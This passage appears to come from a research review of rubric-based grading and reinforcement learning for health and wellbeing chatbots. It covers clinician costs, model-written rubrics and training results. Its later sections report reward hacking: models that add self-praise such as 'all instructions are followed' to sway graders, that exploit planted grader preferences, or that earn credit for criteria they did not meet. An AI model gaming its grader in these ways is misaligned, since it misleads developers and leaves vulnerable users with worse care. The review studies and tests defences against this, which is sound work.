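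Shah and colleagues attribute the rest to improvement in the model's rubrics. But o3 wrote its rubrics only once, so the notes must have changed instead. The clinicians had written their criteria after looking at particular notes, and may have targeted faults that later versions no longer had. Every rubric also had to include criteria on completeness and on avoiding repetition, which makes any two rubrics more alike. The team already had the clinicians' choices of best and worst note for every case, but didn't run the same test on the model's rubrics, so nobody knows how many would have passed.

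The result may not apply to conversations about wellbeing. A grader can compare a note with the transcript of the visit, but there is no such record of what a frightened person needed to hear. The same team reports in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) that clinicians found it hard to turn patients' emotional content into criteria and that long behavioural health transcripts took more time. The scoring formula also had no penalties for harmful sentences. Canvas Medical paid for the study and employed or contracted several of its authors.

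### Reusing what clinicians have already written

HealthRubrics, a set of 7,034 medical questions with rubrics, required less work from clinicians per question. For *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) took the questions from public collections in which people had compared two chatbots' answers. Three physicians chose the better answer to each question, and GPT-5.1 then drafted criteria that fitted the majority's choice. One physician suggested corrections and another audited them, and they repeated this review if they disagreed. About three-quarters of the rubrics needed only one round.

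The 111 physicians spent 632 hours on this, or 5.4 minutes per question. Even if that total leaves out the time they spent choosing between answers, they took about two minutes each time they went over a question, two answers and a list of criteria. A close reader can find a lot to change in a rubric. In *CLR-voyance* (2026), a study of decisions about hospital patients, the clinician who edited the most, out of four, changed the rubrics in 44 of 52 cases and added 30 criteria.

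Lyu, Wang and colleagues then grouped similar criteria, had GPT-5.1 summarize each group, and worked with physicians to edit the summaries into 119 reusable principles. For 16,872 further questions, GPT-5.1 selected the relevant principles (about 23 per question) and turned them into criteria, so no physician wrote those rubrics. The main check on them was indirect. Models trained on principle-based rubrics scored about as well on HealthBench as models trained on the physicians' revisions.

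The principles lose details about the particular person. HealthRubrics describes good mental health support as screening for self-harm or violence, giving routes to crisis help and not replacing a professional diagnosis. These criteria are sensible, but they would not help a grader judge a reply to someone who has just hung up on a crisis line. Most of the physicians were also not mental health specialists, since the largest groups were in surgery and internal medicine.

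Health-SCORE requires no new writing from clinicians. Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues took the physicians' criteria for one part of HealthBench, used software to group the similar ones, and refined the groups by hand into 29 reusable criteria. For each prompt, a model rates the relevance of every criterion and keeps the best matches, about 11 or 12 on average. GPT-4.1 scored 0.445 when its prompt contained only the relevant criteria and 0.328 when it contained all 29. The team measured these scores with HealthBench's original rubrics, which is a fairer test than using Health-SCORE's own criteria, although a model still did the grading.

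Some of the reusable criteria can go wrong when applied out of context. One requires the answer to "provide a combination therapy", which is right for some patients and wrong for others, so the model has to select it at the right time. All selected criteria count equally, so dangerous advice lowers the score no more than verbosity does. Communication quality hardly improved. Because the criteria came from tasks such as writing notes and interpreting test results, none mentions suicide, delusions or loneliness. A developer of a wellbeing chatbot would have to repeat the process with criteria from mental health conversations.

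### When a rubric becomes cheaper than direct review

The published figures are easier to compare in minutes than in dollars because physicians' hourly rates differ. HealthRubrics cost $2.16 per question, about a fourteenth of what Shah and colleagues report per rubric, but its physicians earned $24 an hour, compared with $100 for Shah and colleagues, so the difference in time is only about threefold. A fully checked rubric can take far longer than either. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, planned 30 minutes for a physician to create each case and 15 minutes for each of two reviewers.

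The time direct review takes also varies. In Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues' *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), 27 doctors rated chatbot replies to simulated users with mental health problems. A typical session covered 16 replies in 22 minutes, or about 1.4 minutes per reply. The doctors gave only two ratings per reply, one of them for how realistic the user's message was, so a review against several criteria would probably take longer. The ten minutes in Croxford and colleagues' study is a reasonable upper figure.

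Suppose a developer has 1,000 conversations and wants clinicians' judgements on many responses to each. With direct review, one clinician reads every response. With rubrics, clinicians write one per conversation and a model does the grading, but three clinicians also check 770 responses every quarter (the sample size worked out earlier for detecting a six-point fall in agreement). Over a year that comes to 4 × 770 × 3 = 9,240 reviews, so the two methods take equal clinician time when

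number of responses = 9,240 + (1,000 × minutes per rubric ÷ minutes per review)

| Clinician time per rubric | 1.4 minutes per review | 5 minutes per review | 10 minutes per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 minutes (HealthRubrics) | 13,100 | 10,320 | 9,780 |
| 17.7 minutes (Shah and colleagues) | 21,900 | 12,780 | 11,010 |
| 60 minutes (*JHealthBench-L*) | 52,100 | 21,240 | 15,240 |

In the middle case, rubrics become cheaper after 12,780 responses in a year. Training with eight responses per conversation would reach that number during its second pass through the set. The grader's own cost makes little difference. At 5 cents a response, grading 12,780 responses costs $639, or about as much as six hours of a clinician's time at $100 an hour.

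The checks take more clinician time than the writing here, 770 hours against 295. If a model wrote every rubric with no clinician time, the checks would still be needed, so the break-even point would fall only from 12,780 to 9,240. The 17.7 minutes per rubric may be too low, because Shah and colleagues divide the clinicians' hours by all 3,108 accepted rubrics, but the study used only 1,646. Dividing by 1,646 gives 33.5 minutes and raises the break-even point to 15,940.

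The experiment by Gunjal and colleagues used 20,000 prompts with 16 responses to each. Reviewing every response directly, at five minutes each, would take clinicians about 26,700 hours. Writing a rubric for each prompt would reduce the total to 6,670 hours if each rubric took 17.7 minutes, but only to 20,770 if each took an hour. A single shared rubric that took 100 hours to write would reduce it to 870. These rubric totals all include the time for checks. The largest savings therefore come from reusing criteria across conversations, but reuse also loses detail.

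The calculation treats one clinician's review as equivalent to a grader's score. This understates the grader's value in one respect, because single reviews are noisy. In the study by Weilnhammer and colleagues, the doctors' ratings correlated at 0.41 with each other and at 0.49 with the model's. If every response needed three clinicians, the middle break-even point would fall to 4,260. But a clinician can also object to something that nobody thought to put in the rubric, and more grading can't replace that.

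### Whether a model should write the criteria

The best argument for model-written rubrics is that, at 2 cents each, a developer could have one for every conversation in a training set, including conversations about rare kinds of distress that a small group of clinicians would never have time to write rubrics for. Shah and colleagues recommend using model-written rubrics for routine testing and checking them against clinicians' rubrics as the standard.

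The objection to having a model write the rubric is that both the rubric and the grading then reflect a model's standard of good care. If the rubric leaves out asking whether a user is safe, the grader won't penalize a chatbot for failing to ask, and its agreement with the rubric will still look excellent.

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how much it matters who writes a rubric. They gave graders 1,147 pairs of answers to general requests, mostly unrelated to health, and changed only the source of the criteria. Gemini 3 Flash's choice matched people's preference 58% of the time with its own criteria and 85% of the time with human-written ones, where guessing would give 50%. On safety questions the figures were 25% and 91%, so with its own criteria the model usually picked the answer people liked less.

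That 25% exaggerates the problem somewhat, because the team deliberately looked for pairs in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. Only about 80 pairs concerned safety. Still, having Gemini generate more criteria left its accuracy at about 57%, while two human-written criteria per question raised it to 75%. In one example, a user asked what 120,000 would come to in savings over 30 years without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to ask for the rate, but the model's rubric rewarded an answer that assumed one. Similarly, a chatbot that receives a vague message about not wanting to be here can ask what the user means or assume it.

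People may not have to write the criteria, though. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model derive criteria from about 36,600 pairs of answers, with the better answer in each pair already marked. An open model using those criteria scored 82.8% on the same test, compared with 83.1% using human-written rubrics and 59.0% using criteria it made up for each question. On safety, it scored 83.8% with the derived criteria and 92.5% with the human-written rubrics. The model therefore mostly lacked information about which answers people prefer, which clinicians could supply by choosing between replies.

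In HealthRubrics, models trained on GPT-5.1's unrevised rubric drafts scored 85.3 on a test of medical safety and ethics, compared with 81.7 for models trained on rubrics that physicians had revised. This suggests that the physicians' editing added little on safety. But GPT-5.1 had seen which answer the physicians preferred before drafting the rubrics, so even the drafts contained clinical judgement. The result is therefore not evidence that a model can write good rubrics without clinicians' help.

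Graders may also favour answers from their own model. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found this bias in some graders using HealthBench's criteria. One small Gemma model overrated its own answers by nearly 11 points, and criteria with negative points made the bias worse. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that models rated their own replies 0.9 points less concerning, on a ten-point scale, than other models did, but found no general bias towards models from the same company. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found no such bias, though it compared only one model from each of two families.

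A developer can avoid most of that bias by using a different model as the grader, but this would not reveal criteria missing from the rubric. To look for those, clinicians could choose the better of two replies without seeing the rubric, much as they chose between notes for Shah and colleagues. At 1.4 minutes per reply, 500 such choices would take about 23 hours. Any pair in which the rejected reply scored higher on the rubric would be worth checking for criteria that the model left out.

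## Training experiments that report better responses

Several teams have trained models on rubric scores and found that the responses improved, sometimes by a lot. Training on one grader's scores should at least raise that grader's scores, so evidence from other graders, clinicians and the people in the conversation is stronger.

### Rubrics compared with plain ratings

Much of this work began with *Rubrics as Rewards*, in which Gunjal and colleagues tested whether a list of criteria makes a better reward than a plain rating from 1 to 10. They trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions with each kind of reward, using GPT-4o-mini as the grader for both. GPT-4o wrote the criteria for each question from a reference answer. The best rubric-trained model scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than a model trained on plain ratings.

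That model's grader gave one overall mark instead of scoring each criterion separately. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as whether the response is concise, did worse than criteria written for each question. Rubrics also helped graders of every size, especially the smallest, tell a practitioner-approved answer from a deliberately altered one.

A follow-up experiment used 3,500 HealthBench conversations for training and 1,000 others for testing.

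| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, with no reward | 20.4% |
| Plain rating | 23.9% |
| Plain rating by a grader that sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the grader a reference answer, without any rubric, produced about two-thirds of the improvement over plain ratings (7.8 of 12.0 points). The rubric therefore matters most when no reference answer exists, as is usual in conversations about wellbeing. A developer who had only physicians' criteria would score 34.8% by using them and 23.9% with plain ratings, which is still a large difference.

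GPT-4o-mini graded both the training and the tests, so its errors could have raised both scores. This problem doesn't affect GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam with known answers, on which models trained with rubrics on science questions did up to 7% better. Some of the improvement is therefore real, but the exam doesn't test responses to distress.

The Health-SCORE gain described earlier came from changing GPT-4.1's prompt, without training. The HealthRubrics team trained models, and its reusable principles worked about as well as physicians' revisions.

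### A therapy scale as the reward

Stanford's *TherapyGym* is the project closest to wellbeing. Its rubric is the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, which supervisors use to rate human therapists who practise cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a treatment that works on the links between thoughts, feelings and behaviour. The scale rates each of 11 skills from 0 to 6, including agreeing an agenda and setting homework. The team added four safety flags, including one for failing to address a crisis.

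Two licensed practitioners rated 116 simulated sessions. On the sessions they both rated, they agreed too little about guided discovery and the use of CBT techniques, so the team left those two skills out of the reward. Scores from the grader, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had an average rank correlation of 0.56 with the practitioners' scores, close to the 0.58 between the two practitioners.

The team then trained the small open model Qwen3-4B in short sessions with simulated patients. According to the training grader, its average skill score rose from 0.16 to 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two practitioners, who did not know which model they were rating, found nearly the same gain, from 0.15 to 0.57.

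Two other model graders and an outside clinician also scored the trained model higher. The gain held with two patient simulators that the team had not used in training and extended to the two skills left out of the reward. Adding CBT jargon or extra length to replies did not raise the grader's scores.

The project page for *TherapyGym* gives an example of how responses changed after training. A simulated patient says that their body recoils when they try to talk about their fears. The original model responds with an explanation that the brain is going into survival mode, while the trained model responds with a question about what thought goes through the patient's mind at that moment. A later response from the trained model includes a small experiment for the week, which is to sit with someone called Ivan for five minutes.

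The trained model's replies are recognisably closer to CBT, which is what the scale measures. The same grader gave 110 high-quality sessions led by human counsellors an average of only 0.41, compared with 0.59 for the trained model. But those sessions come from a collection about motivational interviewing, a different method, so the counsellors had no reason to follow the CBT scale. A high score therefore means that a session looks like skilful CBT, and doesn't show that the model is a better counsellor than the humans. The practitioners also rated only 20 sessions from each model.

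The practitioners confirmed a smaller share of the safety gain. The average violation rate fell from 0.38 to 0.13 in the grader's scores but only to 0.20 in the practitioners' scores, a drop about 72% as large. The practitioners found that the trained model failed to address a crisis in 20% of sessions, twice the grader's figure. The published reward formula subtracts 0.1 for each violation and adds 0.17 for each extra point on a single skill. Even this small penalty seems to have reduced violations, because a model trained without it had a violation rate of 0.43, higher than before training.

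### Emotional support on five criteria

Clinicians played a smaller part in *Kardia-R1* (Yuan, Cui and colleagues, 2025), which trained four small open models to give emotional support. It used about 22,000 conversations that GPT-4o had generated around profiles from an online personality forum. During training, a small Qwen model applied a rubric covering relevance, fluency, empathy, consistency with a persona, and safety. The rubric score made up a third of the reward, and the rest came from naming the user's emotion correctly and following a set format.

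GPT-5-mini then scored the results on the same five criteria. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average empathy score rose from 2.59 to 3.74 after the model learned to imitate the easier conversations in the collection, and then to 3.79 after reinforcement learning, which contributed about 4% of the total gain. Across the four models, reinforcement learning raised empathy by between 0.02 and 0.08 and changed safety by between −0.05 and +0.11. Its largest effect on Qwen2.5-7B was on consistency with the persona, which rose from 4.39 to 4.64.

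The rubric did at least preserve what Qwen2.5-7B had learned by imitation. When the team replaced the rubric with a general-purpose reward model, Qwen2.5-7B's empathy score fell to 3.10.

Three psychology experts also preferred Kardia-R1's replies to those of GPT-4o and a specialised counselling model. When the experts couldn't resolve a disagreement through discussion, a language model made the final decision. They didn't compare Kardia-R1 with the version trained only by imitation, so we can't tell from their preference what the rubric contributed.

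Huang, Han and colleagues (2026) got less favourable results when they independently tested Kardia-R1 in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*. They used three other tests of empathy and emotional intelligence, with three graders for each. With every grader, Kardia-R1 scored above its base model on one test and below it on the other two. The researchers were promoting a rival method, and Kardia-R1 had learned to write short replies, which may not suit long role-plays. Still, since it scored below its base model on two related tests, its original gain is probably quite specific to the original rubric or format.

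### Testing with a different grader and different rubrics

Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, separated training from testing more carefully. Their model, based on Qwen3.5-9B, plays a caregiver for someone with dementia. The patient might insist that they have already taken their pills, and the caregiver has to make progress without a confrontation. The researchers intend the model as a practice partner for people learning to give care.

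Part of the reward came from a large Qwen model, which graded whether the conversation advanced the care task, how the caregiver treated the patient, and how the patient seemed at the end. The researchers based these criteria on published clinical scales. The rest of the reward depended on the simulated patient's behaviour. After each turn, fixed rules converted described behaviour, such as crying or pushing the caregiver away, into levels of distress and resistance from 0 to 3. The model being trained earned credit whenever either level fell. A serious safety violation cancelled all credit for the conversation and brought a large penalty. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to rewarding an outcome, although a language model plays the patient.

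For testing, Claude Opus 4.7 applied different rubrics, adapted from questionnaires about doctors' communication.

| Version of the model | Caregiving quality (0 to 1) | Conversations with a serious violation |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.47 | 22.4% |
| After imitation | 0.57 | 14.1% |
| After ordinary GRPO, with all rewards added up | 0.67 | 11.5% |
| After the full method | 0.82 | 2.1% |

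Here reinforcement learning accounts for most of the gain in quality (0.25 of 0.35), unlike in Kardia-R1. How the rewards were combined also made a large difference. Adding only the strict safety rule to another training method cut violations from 7.6% to 2.8% but lowered quality from 0.74 to 0.72.

Six caregivers and four other experts then compared 400 pairs of responses and generally preferred the trained model. Claude's scores matched their majority verdict on 81% of pairs and were higher for the other response on 6%. However, the test was not fully independent of the training. The scenarios were new, but the same simulator played the patients. The two sets of rubrics also overlap. For example, under both, a caregiver loses points for talking to patients as if they were children.

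Huang and colleagues show how much a gain can depend on the grader. They argue that a fixed rubric works poorly for conversations about distress, because someone may need comfort at first and practical help later. They therefore trained a model, partly on 2,800 pairs of responses that people had compared, to write a new rubric for every turn. They used those rubrics to train Qwen2.5-7B, with a DeepSeek model as the grader.

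On EMPA, a test of whole support conversations, the model's score rose from 15 to 96 with a larger DeepSeek model as the grader, from 16 to 84 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 23 to 38 with GPT-5.5. The gain with GPT-5.5 was about a fifth of the gain with DeepSeek. Using graders from the same model family for training and testing can't fully explain this difference, because on another of the tests the gain was larger with Gemini than with DeepSeek. Fifteen annotators with backgrounds related to psychology chose the model's response over those of two rival trained models 51.5% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

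### Training on preferences

A developer could also skip the scoring and train on clinicians' choices between responses. The nearest large experiment is *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs’ Psycho-Counseling Skills* (Zhang, Eack and Chen, 2025), which introduced PsychoCounsel-Preference, a set of about 36,000 response pairs. Professors of social work and psychiatry helped to write seven principles, GPT-4o scored responses against them, and the researchers paired high-scoring responses with low-scoring ones. Clinicians did not choose between the responses in most of these pairs, so the method resembles a rubric and grader with the grading done before training.

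Two psychotherapists checked 200 of the pairs. On average, they agreed with GPT-4o's preference on 88.5% of them, and they agreed with each other on 87%. That is good agreement, but the researchers had kept only pairs whose scores clearly differed, so the therapists saw few close decisions.

Training on the pairs raised Llama 3.1 8B's win rate against GPT-4o from 29% to 73%. A second approach, in which a reward model trained on the same pairs ranked Llama's new responses, raised it to 87%. When the prompt limited responses to about the length of GPT-4o's, the win rate fell to 77% for the best model and 18.5% for the untrained model, so the gain from training was about 58 percentage points with or without the limit.

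These comparisons are a weak test because GPT-4o judged them using the same principles that had produced the training labels. However, any tendency of GPT-4o to favour its own answers would have worked against the trained model. None of these experiments compares a rubric with direct clinician preferences on the same base model and conversations, so they can't show which approach gives more benefit per hour of clinicians' time.

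### Psychiatrists as patients and as raters

In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Google researchers trained Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to conduct a first psychiatric interview and then suggest diagnoses and a plan, and they measured the training gain in several ways. A model grader scored Gemini's interviews with simulated patients on a clinical rubric and deducted points for unsafe or incomplete work.

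On 127 test cases, the average reward rose from 0.294 to 0.564 with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the grader. With a grader from OpenAI, it rose from 0.278 to 0.443, a gain 61% as large.

For 60 of the cases, psychiatrists also played the patients. As graded by Gemini, the trained model's rubric score rose by 0.34 with simulated patients and by 0.21 with the psychiatrists. The simulated patients were evidently easier for the model, perhaps because its training used the same simulator.

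A separate panel of 15 psychiatrists rated the transcripts without knowing which model had produced them. They scored the trained model higher in 46 of the 60 pairs, compared with 55 for the Gemini grader. Their average rating for clinical skill rose from 2.32 to 3.04 on a scale from 1 to 5. That gain is about 18% of the scale's range, close to the grader's 21% on the same transcripts. The published effect sizes differ much more, at 1.48 for the grader and 0.71 for the psychiatrists. An effect size divides the average gain by how much the gain varies between pairs, so noisier human ratings probably explain part of the difference.

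The grader's scores correctly showed that training had helped on average, but they didn't identify the exceptions. The grader scored the trained model higher in all 14 pairs where the psychiatrists did not.

The grader also overstated the improvement in how the model related to patients. Its scores rose most for alliance and communication, from 0.32 to 0.83, while the panel found only a small and statistically insignificant rise in fostering the relationship. The psychiatrists playing patients did rate the trained model as more empathetic (3.39, up from 2.89), but their overall satisfaction rose only from 2.79 to 3.01, which could be due to chance. Their interviews with the trained model took a median of 60 model turns, compared with 8 for the original. Longer interviews help a model collect a full history, but a person in distress might not finish one.

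The trained model still had serious faults. It recommended comprehensive and appropriate treatment in 47% of the interviews with psychiatrists, up from 27%. It failed to arrange sufficiently urgent care in 12.9% of simulated cases designed to hide a danger, down from 30.5%. A model grader produced the urgent-care figures, so they have less support than the treatment figures.

### How much of the gain survives

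The table orders the results roughly from the least to the most independent measurement. Using a new grader with the training rubric is only a partial check, because the result still depends on that rubric. For example, in a third of all comparisons in one HealthBench experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, graders with the rubric preferred the trained model while graders without it preferred the original. Ratings from clinicians who apply the training rubric have the same limitation, so the table lists them before the psychiatrists' ratings, which use a separate scale.

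| Who measured it | Study and measure | Result | How much survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training grader, training rubric | *TherapyGym*, therapy skills | 0.16 to 0.59 | Starting point |
| Training grader, training rubric | *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, reward | 0.294 to 0.564 | Starting point |
| The model that labelled the training data, same principles | Zhang and colleagues, contests won against GPT-4o | 29% to 87% | No independent measure of the same gain |
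| Training grader, physicians' rubric | Gunjal and colleagues, HealthBench | Up to 31% above plain ratings | No second grader for comparison |
| Training grader, psychiatrists playing patients | *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, rubric score | Gain of 0.21, compared with 0.34 in simulation | 62% |
| Different grader, training rubric | *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, reward | 0.278 to 0.443 | 61% |
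| Different grader, training rubric | Yuan and colleagues, empathy | 2.59 to 3.79 | Unknown; 4% of this gain came from reinforcement learning |
| Different grader, different rubric | Song and colleagues, caregiving quality | 0.47 to 0.82 | Unknown; 71% of this gain came from reinforcement learning |
| Different grader, different rubric | Huang and colleagues, EMPA scored by GPT-5.5 | 23 to 38 | 19% of the gain that DeepSeek found |
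| Clinicians, training rubric | *TherapyGym*, therapy skills | 0.15 to 0.57 | Nearly all |
| Clinicians, training rubric | *TherapyGym*, safety violations | 0.38 to 0.20 | 72% |
| Psychiatrists, separate scale | *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, clinical skill | 2.32 to 3.04 out of 5 | Better in 46 of 60 pairs, compared with 55 for the grader |
| People seeking help for themselves | None of these experiments | – | Unknown |

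## Training experiments in which models exploit the grader or the rubric

In most of the experiments described so far, clinicians or a second grader confirmed at least part of the gain. But the reward can keep rising after the responses have stopped improving, or while they get worse. Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI made the most detailed study of this problem and trace it to two causes. Sometimes the grader credits a response for something it doesn't contain, a mistake that better graders make less often. At other times the grader applies the rubric correctly, but the rubric leaves out something that matters, which a better grader can't fix.

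### Credit for criteria the response did not meet

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science questions. Some runs used GPT-4o-mini as the grader because it is cheap, and others used GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate but much more expensive. Before training, the team compared both graders with the majority verdict of a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). On medical criteria, GPT-4o-mini matched the panel 83% of the time and GPT-OSS-120B matched it 92% of the time.

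Every 25 training steps, the team listed the criteria that the grader had started to credit since the previous check. They then calculated the share of these criteria that all three panel models rejected, which they call the exploitation rate.

| Training grader | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

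GPT-4o-mini had 83% agreement but was wrong about 39% of new credits, partly because the untrained model met only about 29% of the medical criteria. Before any training, the grader wrongly credited 10.3% of all criteria and wrongly refused 6.8%. It therefore gave credit on roughly 33 criteria in every 100, and about ten of those credits were mistakes, an error share of 31%. The same calculation for GPT-OSS-120B gives 16%, close to the rate throughout its medical run. Training therefore raised the weak grader's error share and left the strong grader's about the same.

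The exploitation rate may exaggerate the rise, because a criterion that the grader credits, drops and credits again counts as newly credited both times. Once a model stops making real progress, more of its "new" credits come from these reversals, which mostly affect borderline cases. But other measures also show a problem. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel's own score for the responses rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept climbing. On HealthBench, graded by GPT-4.1, the same model rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and fell back to 0.277 by step 450. (The paper reports that it lost 25% of its gain, but these scores imply about a fifth.) The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 and stayed near it.

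Training with the weak grader therefore still improved the model on both measures. On HealthBench, however, it stopped helping before the run was half over, and the training reward did not reveal this. In larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, as it had with 7 billion.

An ordinary validation study might not have warned the developer that training results would differ so greatly between graders. The team also compared the graders with human experts on about 3,200 medical decisions, using other responses and rubrics. GPT-4o-mini's F1, averaged over passes and failures, was 0.763, about four points below GPT-OSS-120B's 0.802. The three panel models scored 0.797 to 0.809.

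The comparison with experts also weakens the paper's claim that its exploitation rates are lower bounds. Requiring all three panel models to reject a credit is a strict test only if they make different mistakes. Each matched the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria, so they probably make many of the same mistakes.

### Three ways a grader gives credit too easily

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the grader wrongly gave credit, and had GPT-5.4 describe what the grader had failed to check in each one. A smaller model then sorted the descriptions. The examples in this table are invented because the study had no conversations about distress.

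| Error | Share of wrong credits | Criterion | Reply that wrongly earns credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a criterion as the whole | 36% | "Names a crisis line and encourages contact with a friend" | Names a crisis line only |
| Treating something implied as if it were stated | 35% | "Asks directly about suicidal thoughts" | Remarks that things must feel very dark |
| Accepting the right topic in place of the exact point | 29% | "Asks whether the pills the user mentioned are within reach" | Recommends storing medicines safely |

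GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The grader's instructions already required every part of a criterion to be met before it gave credit. Splitting compound criteria in two would probably prevent many of the errors in which the grader credited partly met criteria, although the study didn't test this.

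Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, describe a more extreme version they call vacuous credit, in which the grader gives a high mark although the required content is entirely missing. In their example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent operation and whether the schedule depends on the region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only mentions that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader gives credit for asking.

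An experiment to measure how common this is started with 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion during training on HealthBench's physician-written rubrics. GPT-5.5 edited each response twice, once to remove everything the criterion required and once to remove only generic statements. The graders then marked the edited versions.

| Grader | Still gave credit after losing the required content | Still gave credit after losing generic statements |
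|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

The right-hand column shows how much any edit changes the marks. Compared with that baseline, responses lost credit after the required content was deleted in only about 11 more cases in 100 with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, and 25 more with GPT-5.4-mini. If GPT-5.5 sometimes left traces of the content behind, the true figures would be less alarming. Still, using a newer grader with physicians' own criteria did not solve the problem.

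A single credit for something a reply didn't do can reverse whether training encourages or discourages that reply. Suppose a rubric gives 0.2 for asking directly about suicide. Reply A asks and scores 0.5. Reply B doesn't ask but gets the credit by mistake and scores 0.6. Two other replies score 0.4 and 0.5. The average is 0.5, so GRPO reinforces Reply B and the model learns nothing from Reply A. Without the mistake, Reply B would score 0.4 and the average would be 0.45, so training would encourage Reply A and discourage Reply B.

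### Self-praise and other planted weaknesses

Models can also learn to sway the grader directly. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes training Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. Early in the experiments, the model began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, and the grader gave it higher marks.

It is hard to study how a model finds these weaknesses because nobody knows in advance which ones a real grader has. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a testbed called CHERRL, in which the researchers planted the weakness themselves. One copy of a Qwen model scored each response against the rubric. Another copy checked for a single irrelevant feature, such as self-praise, and added 0.5 to the reward if it found that feature.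 The researchers recorded the two scores separately, so they could see when the model being trained began to earn its reward from the feature instead of from better answers.

They trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench conversations with one planted preference at a time, and then tested it on HealthBench.

| Planted preference | Step at which exploitation began | HealthBench score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
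| Phrases that bless the user | 68 | 43.2 |
| Particular words | 91 | 44.4 |
| Praise of its own answer | 460 | 36.1 |
| None | – | 47.4 |
| Untrained model | – | 42.8 |

The preference for blessings eliminated nearly all the benefit of training, and the preference for self-praise left the model worse than before training. On HealthBench, the model never exploited a planted preference for a rigid format, but on a dataset of general instructions it began to do so at step 301.

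Wang and colleagues think the timing depends on whether a feature already tends to appear in good answers. In the first 60 steps, before any exploitation, the odds of self-praise were only about half as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones, and the model took at least 460 steps to exploit it on either dataset. Blessings and the favoured words were about equally common in both groups of answers, and the model found them within 120 steps. The explanation is plausible, because training reinforces whatever accompanies a good answer. But it rests on six runs, and a bonus of 0.5 is probably larger than most real graders' preferences. (The pattern also held with a bonus of 0.3.)

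### Making the grader harder to fool

The best-supported remedy is a more accurate grader. GPT-OSS-120B kept the exploitation rate low in both subjects, and the medical model trained with it scored higher on HealthBench. But a more accurate grader is expensive to use because it has to mark every response at every step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 only for periodic checks because it costs 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini.

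A developer can also improve a cheap grader through training. He et al. trained Llama 4 Maverick to grade by showing it experts' verdicts and reasons, then rewarding it for matching experts on further examples. Its F1 against human labels rose from 0.515 to 0.728, about the same as the 0.723 scored by o3-mini, a stronger reasoning model. The training used about 19,000 labelled examples. At five minutes each, clinicians would need nearly 1,600 hours to label that many, which is a large part of the time a grader is supposed to save.

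Another common suggestion is to use several graders together, but none of these experiments trained a model against a mix of graders. The evidence comes from an older study, cited by Yang and colleagues, of learned reward models, which predict a single score without a rubric. It found that ensembles of these models reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. Combining rubric graders probably has the same limit, since Mahmoud and colleagues found that two very different graders made the same kinds of mistakes.

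Fan and Yoon changed the grader to give each criterion three scores, for whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts. If a criterion requires asking about suicide, a reply that never asks should score zero, however caring it sounds. Removing these checks from their full method lowered accuracy on the hardest HealthBench questions modestly, from 13.0 to 11.8 out of 100. The same model gives all three scores, so it can still credit content that isn't there.

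He and colleagues added two criteria to every rubric to stop self-praise. One requires a clean response without odd additions such as wordy self-evaluation, and the other requires that the last sentence isn't cut off. They write that this fully solved the problem. Their evidence is a qualitative comparison of responses with and without the criteria, so they give no figures on how often self-praise came back or what replaced it.

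Developers may also be able to find a grader's weak points before training. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied graders that check mathematics answers. For each kind of empty answer, they multiplied how often the starting model produced it by how often the grader accepted it. The kind with the highest product was the first loophole the model exploited in all 12 main runs where it exploited one.

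Another option is to detect exploitation as it happens. Wang and colleagues built a language-model agent that reads the prompts, responses, scores and rubrics in the training log. It compares early responses with late ones, identifies a possible shortcut, counts how often it appears, and estimates when it began. The agent found all six cases of exploitation, with an average error of 20 steps in the estimated start. Simpler monitors that read each step separately missed three of the six. But every log in that comparison contained one planted weakness that the model had exploited, so the result doesn't provide a false-alarm rate or show whether the agent could tell apart several real weaknesses at once.

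### When the grader is right and the rubric is incomplete

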